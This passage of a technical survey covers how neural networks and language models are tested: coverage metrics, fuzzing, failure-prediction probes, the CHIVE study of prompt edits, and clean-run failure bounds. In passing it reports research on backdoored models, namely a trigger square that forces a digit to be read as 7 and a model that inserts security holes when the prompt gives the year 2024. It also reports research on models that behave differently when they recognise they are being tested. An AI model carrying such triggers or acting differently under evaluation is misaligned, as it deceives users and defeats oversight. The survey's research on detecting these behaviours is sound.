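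Researchers also disagree about using mutants to represent real faults. Chen and colleagues describe one study of 357 real faults in which test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults. Another study, on 231 of these faults, found that this relationship nearly disappeared among suites of equal size. The safest reading of all this work is that a coverage report is good for showing where tests are missing, but the percentage is a weak guide to how many bugs the tests will find.

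### Coverage as a guide for fuzzing

Fuzzing is automated random testing. A basic fuzzer feeds random data to a program and watches for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs and changes them at random. When a changed input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps that input and makes further changes to it.

Suppose a program accepts a file only if the first four bytes match a fixed code, and checks them one at a time. Random data passes all four checks about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer detects that a correct first byte reaches a new branch, so it keeps that input and can work on the second byte. If each attempt changes only the next byte, the fuzzer needs about 1,000 attempts on average. The advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes at once, because a partly correct code then reaches no new branch.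 EPO, the prompt search described earlier, failed to find passwords of two or three tokens for the same reason.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covered and the number of bugs it found. However, the fuzzers' ranking by coverage did not closely match their ranking by bugs found. Coverage works well for guiding a fuzzer's search but is an imperfect way to choose between fuzzers.

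### Neuron coverage

In 2017, Pei and colleagues adapted coverage to neural networks in a testing tool called DeepXplore. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

NC(T, t) = |{n : aₙ(x) > t for some x in T}| / N

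Here T is the set of test inputs, aₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and N is the number of neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons whose activations all stayed between 0 and 1 on the training data, and a tester runs two inputs.

| Neuron | Activation on input 1 | Activation on input 2 | Covered at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
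| 4 | 0.4 | 1.3 | Yes |

Neuron coverage is 75% at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0, input 1 alone gives 100%, and at 0.75 both inputs together give 50%. The score therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which the tester has to choose.

It also leaves out a lot of information. For example, neuron 1 counts as covered even though no test has given it a low value. In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed a set of finer criteria called DeepGauge. The table shows four of them applied to the same two inputs.

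| Criterion | What the tests have to reach | What it was meant to fix | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) | Each of k equal sections of a neuron's training range | One high activation doesn't test the neuron's other values | 7 of 16 sections, with k = 4 |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | Values below and above the training range | Ordinary tests rarely push neurons to extremes | 1 of 8 boundaries |
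| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | Values above the training range | The same, for high values only | 1 of 4 neurons |
| Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) | A place among the k most active neurons in the layer | A fixed threshold ignores how active the other neurons are | 2 of 4 neurons, with k = 1 |

An input can also be unusual because it produces a rare combination of activations that are each normal. Surprise adequacy, which another group proposed in 2019, compares the input's whole pattern of activations with the patterns from the training data. The score is high if the input's pattern is far from the training patterns or improbable given them. Surprise coverage then divides the range of possible scores into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. A test set containing only near-copies of the training data would cover few intervals, and so would one containing only bizarre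 inputs.

### What high neuron coverage predicts

Full neuron coverage can be very easy to reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports neuron coverage for networks that read handwritten digits. With a threshold of 0, 800 images of a single digit covered every neuron in one network, so a tester who stopped at 100% could have tried only one of the ten digits. In another network, a tenth of the standard test images achieved as much neuron coverage as the full set.

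The stricter criteria are harder to satisfy, but low scores on them are difficult to interpret. In one network, the standard 10,000 test images reached only 0.87% of the boundaries that NBC counts. A programmer can usually write a test to reach an unexecuted line of code, but there may be no realistic image that would push a given neuron beyond its training maximum.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, examined whether coverage predicts how many faults a test set finds. They used natural images because many earlier results relied on images altered to fool the network. They also counted each group of similar misclassified images as one fault, to avoid counting mistakes with the same apparent cause more than once. Across four datasets and five networks, they found no correlation between coverage and the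 number of faults found.

A measure of how varied the images were did much better and took less time to compute. Aghababaeyan and colleagues passed the images through a separate network, VGG-16, and used its activations to describe each one. They then calculated

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

where each row of V describes one image in the test set S. The result is the square of the volume that these rows span. Two nearly identical images span almost no volume, while very different ones span a lot. This method treats the network under test as a black box, although it does use the internals of VGG-16.

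The evidence on robustness is also discouraging. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues measured coverage and robustness in 100 image classifiers. One of their robustness scores estimates how much an image must change before the network's answer changes. This score had a weak negative correlation with neuron coverage, between −0.16 and −0.29.

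Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network trained on a given dataset, so this result compares networks rather than test sets. In an experiment more relevant to testers, they added altered images to the tests, measured the increase in coverage, and retrained each network with images of the same kind. Larger increases in coverage did not go with larger gains in robustness for any criterion, and for TKNC the correlation was negative on one of the two datasets.

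Yang and colleagues found the same in a study of nine networks. Networks retrained on images that raised coverage were no better than networks retrained on images that did not. Gradient-based adversarial attacks also found more failures than coverage-guided searches. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which rewarding such an attack for raising neuron coverage made it less successful.

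### The case for coverage

One of several replies to these criticisms is that coverage-guided searches find different failures from gradient attacks. Yang and colleagues report that training a network to resist gradient attacks did not repair the failures that a coverage-guided search had found. This was true even when the guided search was limited to changes similar to the attacks' adjustments of pixel values, so its ability to rotate and blur images does not fully explain the result.

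The finer criteria can also register faults that basic neuron coverage misses. Usman and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a network classify any digit as a 7 if the image had a white square in one corner. When they replaced up to 10% of the images in a clean test set with images containing the square, KMNC, NBC and SNAC rose, but neuron coverage did not rise at any threshold. Because the researchers already had the trigger, this doesn't show that a tester could use these criteria to find one.

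*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found that coverage differed between ordinary queries and attacks on a language model.

Yuan and colleagues responded to the criticism in 2023 with a new criterion, NLC. They argued that thresholds discard information and that neurons in a layer do not act independently. NLC instead adds up how much the neurons' activations vary and how much they vary together. In their experiments, it outperformed the older criteria.

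*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) points out that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If a neuron's activations on two inputs are 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any input that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found that changing the order lowered it by as much as 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still guide a search for new inputs.

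### Ranking tests by the model's uncertainty

Testers often have far more unlabelled inputs than they can check by hand. Test prioritization puts the inputs most likely to fail first. A tester could choose inputs that add the most coverage or have the highest surprise scores, but a much simpler method called DeepGini uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers:

score(x) = 1 − Σ p_c²

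Here p_c is the probability of answer c. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is 0.04. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 0.64, so a person should check that input first.

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, trained 32,200 models and confirmed an earlier finding that DeepGini ranks tests better than neuron coverage and surprise coverage do. An even simpler score, the probability of the model's top answer, worked equally well. These internal measurements were therefore worse for ranking tests than a number the network already outputs. However, ranking by uncertainty puts confident mistakes at the bottom of the list, and a model with a backdoor may be very confident in its wrong answer.

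### Coverage in language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, but *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. The main experiments used BERT, T5 and Llama 2 on tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing and whether a review is positive.

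The researchers started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set. One contained noisy inputs, which the model still classified correctly, such as a question with "How" misspelt as "Htow". The other contained erroneous inputs, which changed the model's answer, such as one with "medicine" misspelt as "medicwne". If coverage is sensitive to failures, the erroneous inputs should increase it more than the noisy ones. The table shows the increases, in percentage points, for decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama 2.

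| Criterion | Added by noisy inputs | Added by erroneous inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage (links between neurons) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

On average across the models and criteria, erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than noisy ones (another passage in the results gives 0.28%). Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to be much use. A tester who saw SNAC rise by 22 points could not tell whether the new inputs had exposed thousands of failures or merely contained typing errors. Neuron coverage with a high threshold separated the two sets best in this table, but even then noisy inputs added nearly half as much coverage as erroneous ones.

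Coverage was better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the original 5,000 inputs with sets made by repeatedly rewording a small sample of them. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion. In a similar test, it correctly ranked sets by how well they represented different categories in 30 of the 33 combinations. Most of the mistakes involved NLC or neuron coverage with a low threshold. Ren and colleagues took the design of the first test from the NLC study. Kim and colleagues object to that design because a more diverse set need not have higher coverage. This is a fair objection to judging coverage criteria by diversity, but a tester who wants to measure diversity can still use the result.

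Ren and colleagues also tried using coverage to guide fuzzing. They started with 1,000 sentences and generated 10,000 new ones by swapping synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the guided searches, they kept any sentence that raised coverage and used it to generate more.

| Search | Failures per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
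| Guided by NBC | 1,815 |
| Guided by SNAC | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Guidance from all three criteria raised the failure rate by 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more failures for the same number of inputs. A random search would need about 2,900 extra inputs to find as many. Calculating the coverage took about 265 seconds, so guidance is worthwhile only if generating and checking the extra inputs would take longer.

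Some of the gain may come from repeated changes rather than coverage. The random search changed only the original sentences, while the guided searches also changed sentences they had already altered. Repeated changes can move a sentence further from its original meaning and make a different answer more likely, or even correct. A better control would keep as many altered sentences as the guided searches did but choose them at random.

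The study may also make coverage look weaker than it could be. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the words in an input, which can hide a strong response to a single word. The models are also old and small by current standards, with at most seven billion parameters in the main experiments. But results were similar for all three models, so there is no sign that coverage improves with size.

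### Covering features instead of neurons

Usman and colleagues suggested developing criteria that have a meaning as well as a place in the network's structure. SAE features are an obvious candidate. If an SAE has a dictionary of M features, feature coverage could be defined as

FC(T, t) = |{j : αⱼ > t at some word of some input in T}| / M

where αⱼ is the weight of feature j at that word.

This would fix two of the problems with neuron coverage. Only a few features are active at each word, so a handful of prompts could not cover the whole dictionary. The tester could also use gaps in coverage to decide what to test next. If no prompt had activated a feature labelled "drug doses", the tester could write questions about drug doses and check that they activated it.

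But feature coverage would probably have missed the Russian replies from Claude Opus 4.6. A question about Moscow that the model answered well could cover the "Russia" feature. To catch the failure, the tester would need to cover combinations of features and circumstances. A dictionary of a million features has about 500 billion pairs, most of which may never occur in real text.

The percentage would also be hard to interpret. An SAE with a larger dictionary would give a different score for the same tests, and a concept missing from the dictionary could never be counted as untested. Spelling mistakes might also activate new features without causing failures, just as they raised neuron coverage in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

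Ren and colleagues did not test feature coverage, but their results on neurons suggest it would be more useful for checking the variety of a test set than for detecting failures. Researchers could test this by building two test sets of the same size, one chosen to cover as many features as possible and the other chosen by a black-box measure of diversity, and counting the distinct failures each one reveals.

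## Predicting from activations which inputs will fail

Coverage was a poor way to decide which test inputs to check first. The model's output probabilities worked better, and activations might work better still. A failure probe uses activations to estimate how likely the model is to get an input wrong, sometimes before the model has written any of its answer.

### How to build a failure probe

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built probes that read only the question. Their procedure has five steps:

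1. Give the model thousands of questions with known answers, such as which country the city of Hungerford is in. Save the activation vector at the last token of each question, at many layers.
2. Let the model answer, and label each answer right or wrong.
3. At each layer, average the vectors from the questions the model got right (μ_right) and from those it got wrong (μ_wrong). The difference, w = μ_right − μ_wrong, is a direction in activation space.
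4. Score a new question by how far its vector h lies along that direction.
5. Pick the layer where the scores best separate right from wrong answers, then test the probe on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

The score in step 4 is

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A low score predicts a wrong answer. Many researchers use logistic regression instead, which searches for the direction that predicts the labels best and gives a probability.

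To flag questions, a tester also needs a threshold score. They could choose one that wrongly flags 5% of the questions the model answered correctly in a separate labelled set, and then use it for new questions.

Researchers usually compare probes by their AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. Aghzal and colleagues reported this measure as AUC for the web agent's probe. Suppose two failures have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

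A predictor with an AUROC of 0.80 can still miss most failures when few false alarms are acceptable. If the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of successes will catch about 32% of failures. At an AUROC of 0.65, it will catch about 14%. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare failures are, which has a large effect on precision.

### Wrong answers to factual questions

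Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested the probes, without retraining, on other trivia questions and on five different kinds of question. They compared the probes with two methods that don't use activations. One was to train a predictor on the same right-or-wrong labels, using a separate model's numerical summary of each question's text. The other was to ask the model how confident it was, from 0 to 100%. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models.

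| Test questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text alone predicted failures slightly better than the activations did, but the probe did better when the type of question changed. A text-based predictor can learn that a model is weak on certain trivia topics, which doesn't help with arithmetic, whereas the probe seems to detect something closer to the model's confidence. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence predicted its arithmetic performance better than the probe did (0.91 compared with 0.84).

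None of the methods worked on the word problems, which take several steps. A model can understand such a problem and still make a mistake halfway through, and the activations at the end of the question, which come before the mistake, might contain no sign of it.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer. Those questions had even lower scores than the ones the models got wrong, which supports the idea that the probe measures confidence. If so, it will miss confident mistakes. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and that question had one of the highest scores among those it got wrong. A tester who checked the lowest-scoring questions first would reach it near the end.

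Two other studies found less transfer between sets of questions. *DECK* (2026) also trained probes on trivia, for Llama 3 8B, and reports an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74 on held-out trivia. On another set of questions, only one of the four layers was reliably better than chance, and only slightly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on three datasets and tested each on the other two. For a Llama model, the probes beat always guessing the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points of accuracy on their own dataset and by 15.2 points on the others. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the transferred probes were on average less accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe will transfer just because a similar one did on another model.

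### Mathematics, code and longer reasoning

Probes do better on mathematics when they are trained on it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to predict success on maths and coding problems from activations just before the model starts its reply. They compared the probes with two simple baselines, one using the problem's word frequencies and the other its length. The table shows AUROC for mathematics. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, they used the most common of five answers, and for the other two models they used a single answer.

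| Model | Problems solved | Probe | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe usually beat both baselines, although for Qwen2.5-1.5B counting the words in the problem worked better. On code, word frequencies came closer to the probe, with a best AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.91 for the best probe.

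The last three rows matter most for current models, which typically reason at length before answering. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned more, it solved more problems, and its remaining failures became harder to predict. Predictions from word frequencies also got worse, so the probe kept most of its lead. A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated patterns, still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was probably still there in a form that a linear probe can't extract. However, the same kind of probe did much worse than a linear one at predicting how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts.

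Even imperfect predictions can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each problem to whichever of five model settings offered the best balance of expected success and cost. On one mathematics benchmark, this routing matched the accuracy of the strongest setting at about 70% lower cost. They did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code.

### Whose activations predict the failure

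A probe might predict failures by detecting information found only in the model's own activations, such as signs of a failed attempt to recall a fact. Or it might detect only that the question is hard. In that case, another model's activations should work just as well, and the tester wouldn't need access to the internals of the model under test.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, would answer correctly. The probes used the model's own activations, the other models' activations, or a separate model that summarises text. On the full test sets, another model's activations worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics.

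This result is hard to interpret because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A sign that one model will fail is often a good sign that the other will too, so Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but still had none for mathematical ones.

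*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found something similar when larger models predicted correctness themselves. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right, probably because it knew more of the answers. So a tester looking for wrong answers may do better with a stronger model than with a probe.

### Failures partway through the reasoning

A probe can also read the activations after the model has finished reasoning, when any mistake has already happened. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using hard mathematics problems. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and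 0.77. The probe was reliably better, but by less than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

To identify the kind of failure, they also cut each piece of reasoning off at many points, let the model continue several times from each, and counted how often it reached the right answer. For some problems, the model almost never succeeded from any point. For others, it could still succeed until one particular step, such as a sign error, after which it almost never recovered. In the remaining cases, another attempt from any point still had a reasonable chance of success.

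At a threshold of 0.5, the larger model's probe missed 81% of the failures caused by one fatal step and 47% of those where another attempt could have worked. The probe was still well calibrated overall, in that its probabilities matched how often answers were right, which was possible because wrong answers were a minority of the data. Good overall calibration can therefore hide a very low detection rate for one type of failure.

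Finding the fatal step was even harder. These steps tend to come late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared the probes with a rule that predicts a late step from the length of the reasoning alone. No single probe did better than this rule. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step did worse than the rule or tied with it in all ten runs. This is a poor result by the standards of software fault localization, because the probes can indicate a failure but can't locate it better than a crude rule can.

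### Checking whether the usual mechanism is working

An ordinary probe learns any pattern that correlates with failure in its training data, including patterns unrelated to how the model solves the task. The web agent's probe, for example, learned from the layout of the action list. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by using only activations that experiments had shown to affect the model's answer.

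Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate result the model must compute. In the task with two names, where one person gives something to the other, this could be whether the recipient is named first or second. The researchers then search for directions in activation space that carry this result. They copy the activations along candidate directions from one prompt into another and keep the directions for which the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts.

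To judge a new prompt, they copy its activations along those directions into k other prompts that the model answers correctly. Suppose the model's answer to the new prompt is the first person named. One of the k prompts might be "Katie and Vanessa go to the park, and Katie gives a bone to", which the model normally completes with "Vanessa". If the model reached its new answer in the usual way, the copied activations should change "Vanessa" to "Katie". The score is the share of the k prompts where the expected change occurs:

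score = (number of prompts that give the expected answer) / k

A low score suggests that the usual mechanism didn't produce the new answer, which is therefore more likely to be wrong. The method doesn't have to explain the error, so it avoids the trouble circuits had reproducing a model's mistakes. It needs the model's answer but doesn't need to know the correct one.

Huang and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B. They trained or set up each method on familiar prompts, then changed details in the prompts that shouldn't affect the answer but made the model less accurate. The table gives AUROC for three tasks. The ordinary probe reads the last token of the prompt, and the output probability is the probability the model gives to the first tokens of its answer.

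| Task | Prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Ordinary probe | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a given range? | Familiar | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.793 |
| | Lira sign instead of dollar sign | 0.856 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Which of two people receives the object? | Familiar | 0.999 | 0.822 | 0.935 |
| | Names in another language | 0.997 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Familiar | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.810 |
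| | Distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.694 | 0.770 |

On familiar price questions, the ordinary probe was the best of the three. When the currency sign changed, its AUROC fell most of the way to chance, while counterfactual simulation's fell by only about 0.05. Across ten such changes in five tasks, counterfactual simulation did best on eight, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'.

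Moving an ordinary probe to the verified directions also helped in several cases. With names in another language, its AUROC rose from 0.607 to 0.806. This is good evidence that knowing which activations affect the answer helps predict failures on unfamiliar prompts.

The method depends on someone having worked out how the model does the task. The exam questions cover 57 subjects and share little beyond their multiple-choice format, so the researchers could specify only a very incomplete mechanism. On familiar questions, the output probability was a slightly better predictor. The method also requires running the model k times for each prompt. It would be hard to apply to a request such as "review this contract", because nobody has a short list of intermediate results for that task.

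### Explaining failures that occur in ordinary use

Users mostly make requests of that kind. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools for reading activations help predict what causes a model's odd behaviour on these requests. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that finds such behaviour and establishes its causes by experiment.

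One case involved this line of code in an animation script:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

In one script, `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, although the parameter names suggest a different range. When asked to explain the script, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B described the range as 2 to 9, or made the equivalent mistake, in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in one of 30 responses.

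Further edits narrowed down the cause. Renaming the parameters "upper" and "lower" reduced the error rate to about 57%, while adding a comment that explained what they did reduced it only to 73%. Removing the rest of the script made little difference. The original names apparently misled the model, even though it often worked through the arithmetic correctly before giving the wrong range.

CHIVE does this in four stages:

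1. It runs the model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour, and writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether a response shows it.
3. An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, runs the model again on each version, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Separate judges check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

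#### The prediction task

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims for another AI system, the predictor, to judge. Each claim was that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They based true claims on edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and false claims on edits that had changed it by 15 points or less. The false claims are fairly hard to reject, because the agent had chosen each of those edits as worth testing.

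The predictor reads the conversation and the claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. This is close to the predictive standard that Lee and colleagues set for interpretability. The researchers compared a predictor that had only the conversation with predictors that could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor chooses part of the conversation and asks, for example, what the model was planning there.
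- A natural language autoencoder gives a written description of the activations at each of up to 32 tokens per call.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with a short label for each feature.

The main test used 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. The table gives AUROC for predictors from three companies.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
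|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini much worse at predicting. The tools also didn't help Opus with claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and tokens, rewrote the instructions by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve them. None of this helped. The tools also failed to help on the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma, before the researchers removed those with vague or confounded causes.

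#### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did take account of the tools. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on about one claim in eight, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". These changes lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In each true claim, one thing causes another. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both things, but the descriptions that Opus requested explicitly stated the causal link for only three of the 479 true claims (0.6%). Looking at every token in the conversation raised this to only 1.2%, so choosing better tokens would not have helped much.

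Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to a prediction based on the conversation alone raised its AUROC by only 0.001, because a reader could already get nearly all of that information from the text.

In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions at that word were about famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour. The predictor had got this right without the descriptions.

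In another case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The descriptions contained nothing about which models can generate text, so the predictor correctly expected the reminder to have no effect.

Similar tools have helped find planted behaviours, perhaps because a planted behaviour often activates concepts that are missing from the prompt. The cause of an ordinary failure is usually already in the prompt, like the parameter names in `randomNum`, so a tool that shows it again doesn't help much.

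Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tools contributed to earlier successes. They told an older model, Opus 4.1, about Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies without revealing the cause, and asked for its five best guesses. Its first guess was the correct cause, malformed training data, in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 included that cause in its first three guesses in six of ten attempts. The internal evidence may still have helped to choose between explanations, but a tester could have found the correct one without it.

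#### What the test leaves out

The predictors could read activations but not change them, which rules out activation patching, steering and counterfactual simulation. The true label comes from editing the prompt, so a predictor that could edit the prompt would just be running the experiment, and one that could change activations might come close to doing so. The three tools tested also read activations rather than weights or circuits, and the causal link might be visible only in those. The best achievable score is unknown, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

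Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a tester with access to the model would just try the edit. They treat the task as a stand-in for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Early results on that problem are not encouraging. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried ten probes on a model trained to produce a marker of this unspoken awareness. Just before the model began to reason, the best probe predicted the marker with a median AUROC of only 0.66 across four benchmarks.

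### Why probes worked and the tools did not

A failure probe only has to rank inputs by risk, which doesn't require information about the cause of failure. A probe trained on explanations of code might flag the `randomNum` script as risky, but it wouldn't identify the parameter names as the cause. CHIVE's predictors, by contrast, started from a known failure and had to identify its cause.

The probes also learned from labelled examples of the outcome they had to predict, whereas the three tools learned to describe activations in general. Karvonen and colleagues showed how much such labels can help by training Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about its own behaviour, which brought its AUROC on new claims to within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. In a separate comparison, a Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen did as well as Qwen itself, so the improvement came from the labels rather than from any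 private access Qwen had to its own workings. The researchers suggest also training the activation-reading tools on these claims, which might help.

Access to the model also differed. Huang and colleagues got their best results by changing activations, which CHIVE's rules forbid. The CHIVE result is therefore strong evidence against three ways of reading activations, but it doesn't rule out predicting an edit's effect with other kinds of internal analysis.

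The strength of the baseline matters at least as much. Probes often beat word frequencies by 0.1 or more, but their lead over eleven well-chosen features of the written reasoning was only 0.03 or 0.04. When the baseline was a frontier model that had read the whole conversation, the activation-reading tools added nothing. The tasks differ, so these figures don't establish a trend, but a probe that has only beaten word counts may not be worth using if a strong model could read the same text.

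The need for labels also limits how far probes can predict failures before release. Cencerrado and colleagues found that 160 labelled trivia questions were enough to train a useful probe, but their models got a large share of the questions wrong. If a probe needs 80 examples of failure and the model fails on one input in a hundred, someone has to grade about 8,000 answers to find those 80 failures before the probe can be trained. Counterfactual simulation needs no examples of failure, but someone must already have worked out the mechanism.

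## Estimating failures that no test has yet shown

A failure probe ranks inputs that a tester already has. Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know how often it will fail on inputs nobody has tried, even if it has passed every test so far.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all uses, and a tester runs n independent tests that resemble real use. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time, the tester solves

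(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean tests it is 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in ten million uses. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. To lower the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses, the tester would need 30 million clean tests.

Even that many tests would not reveal a failure if they left out the conditions in real use that trigger it. The model trained to insert security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024 could pass 30 million prompts dated 2023.

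### Residual risk in software

Software testers call the chance that the next test reveals a bug the residual risk. Marcel Böhme, a software engineering researcher, estimates it with a formula that, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German naval codes. Biologists use the same formula to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species:

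chance of a new species ≈ n₁ / N

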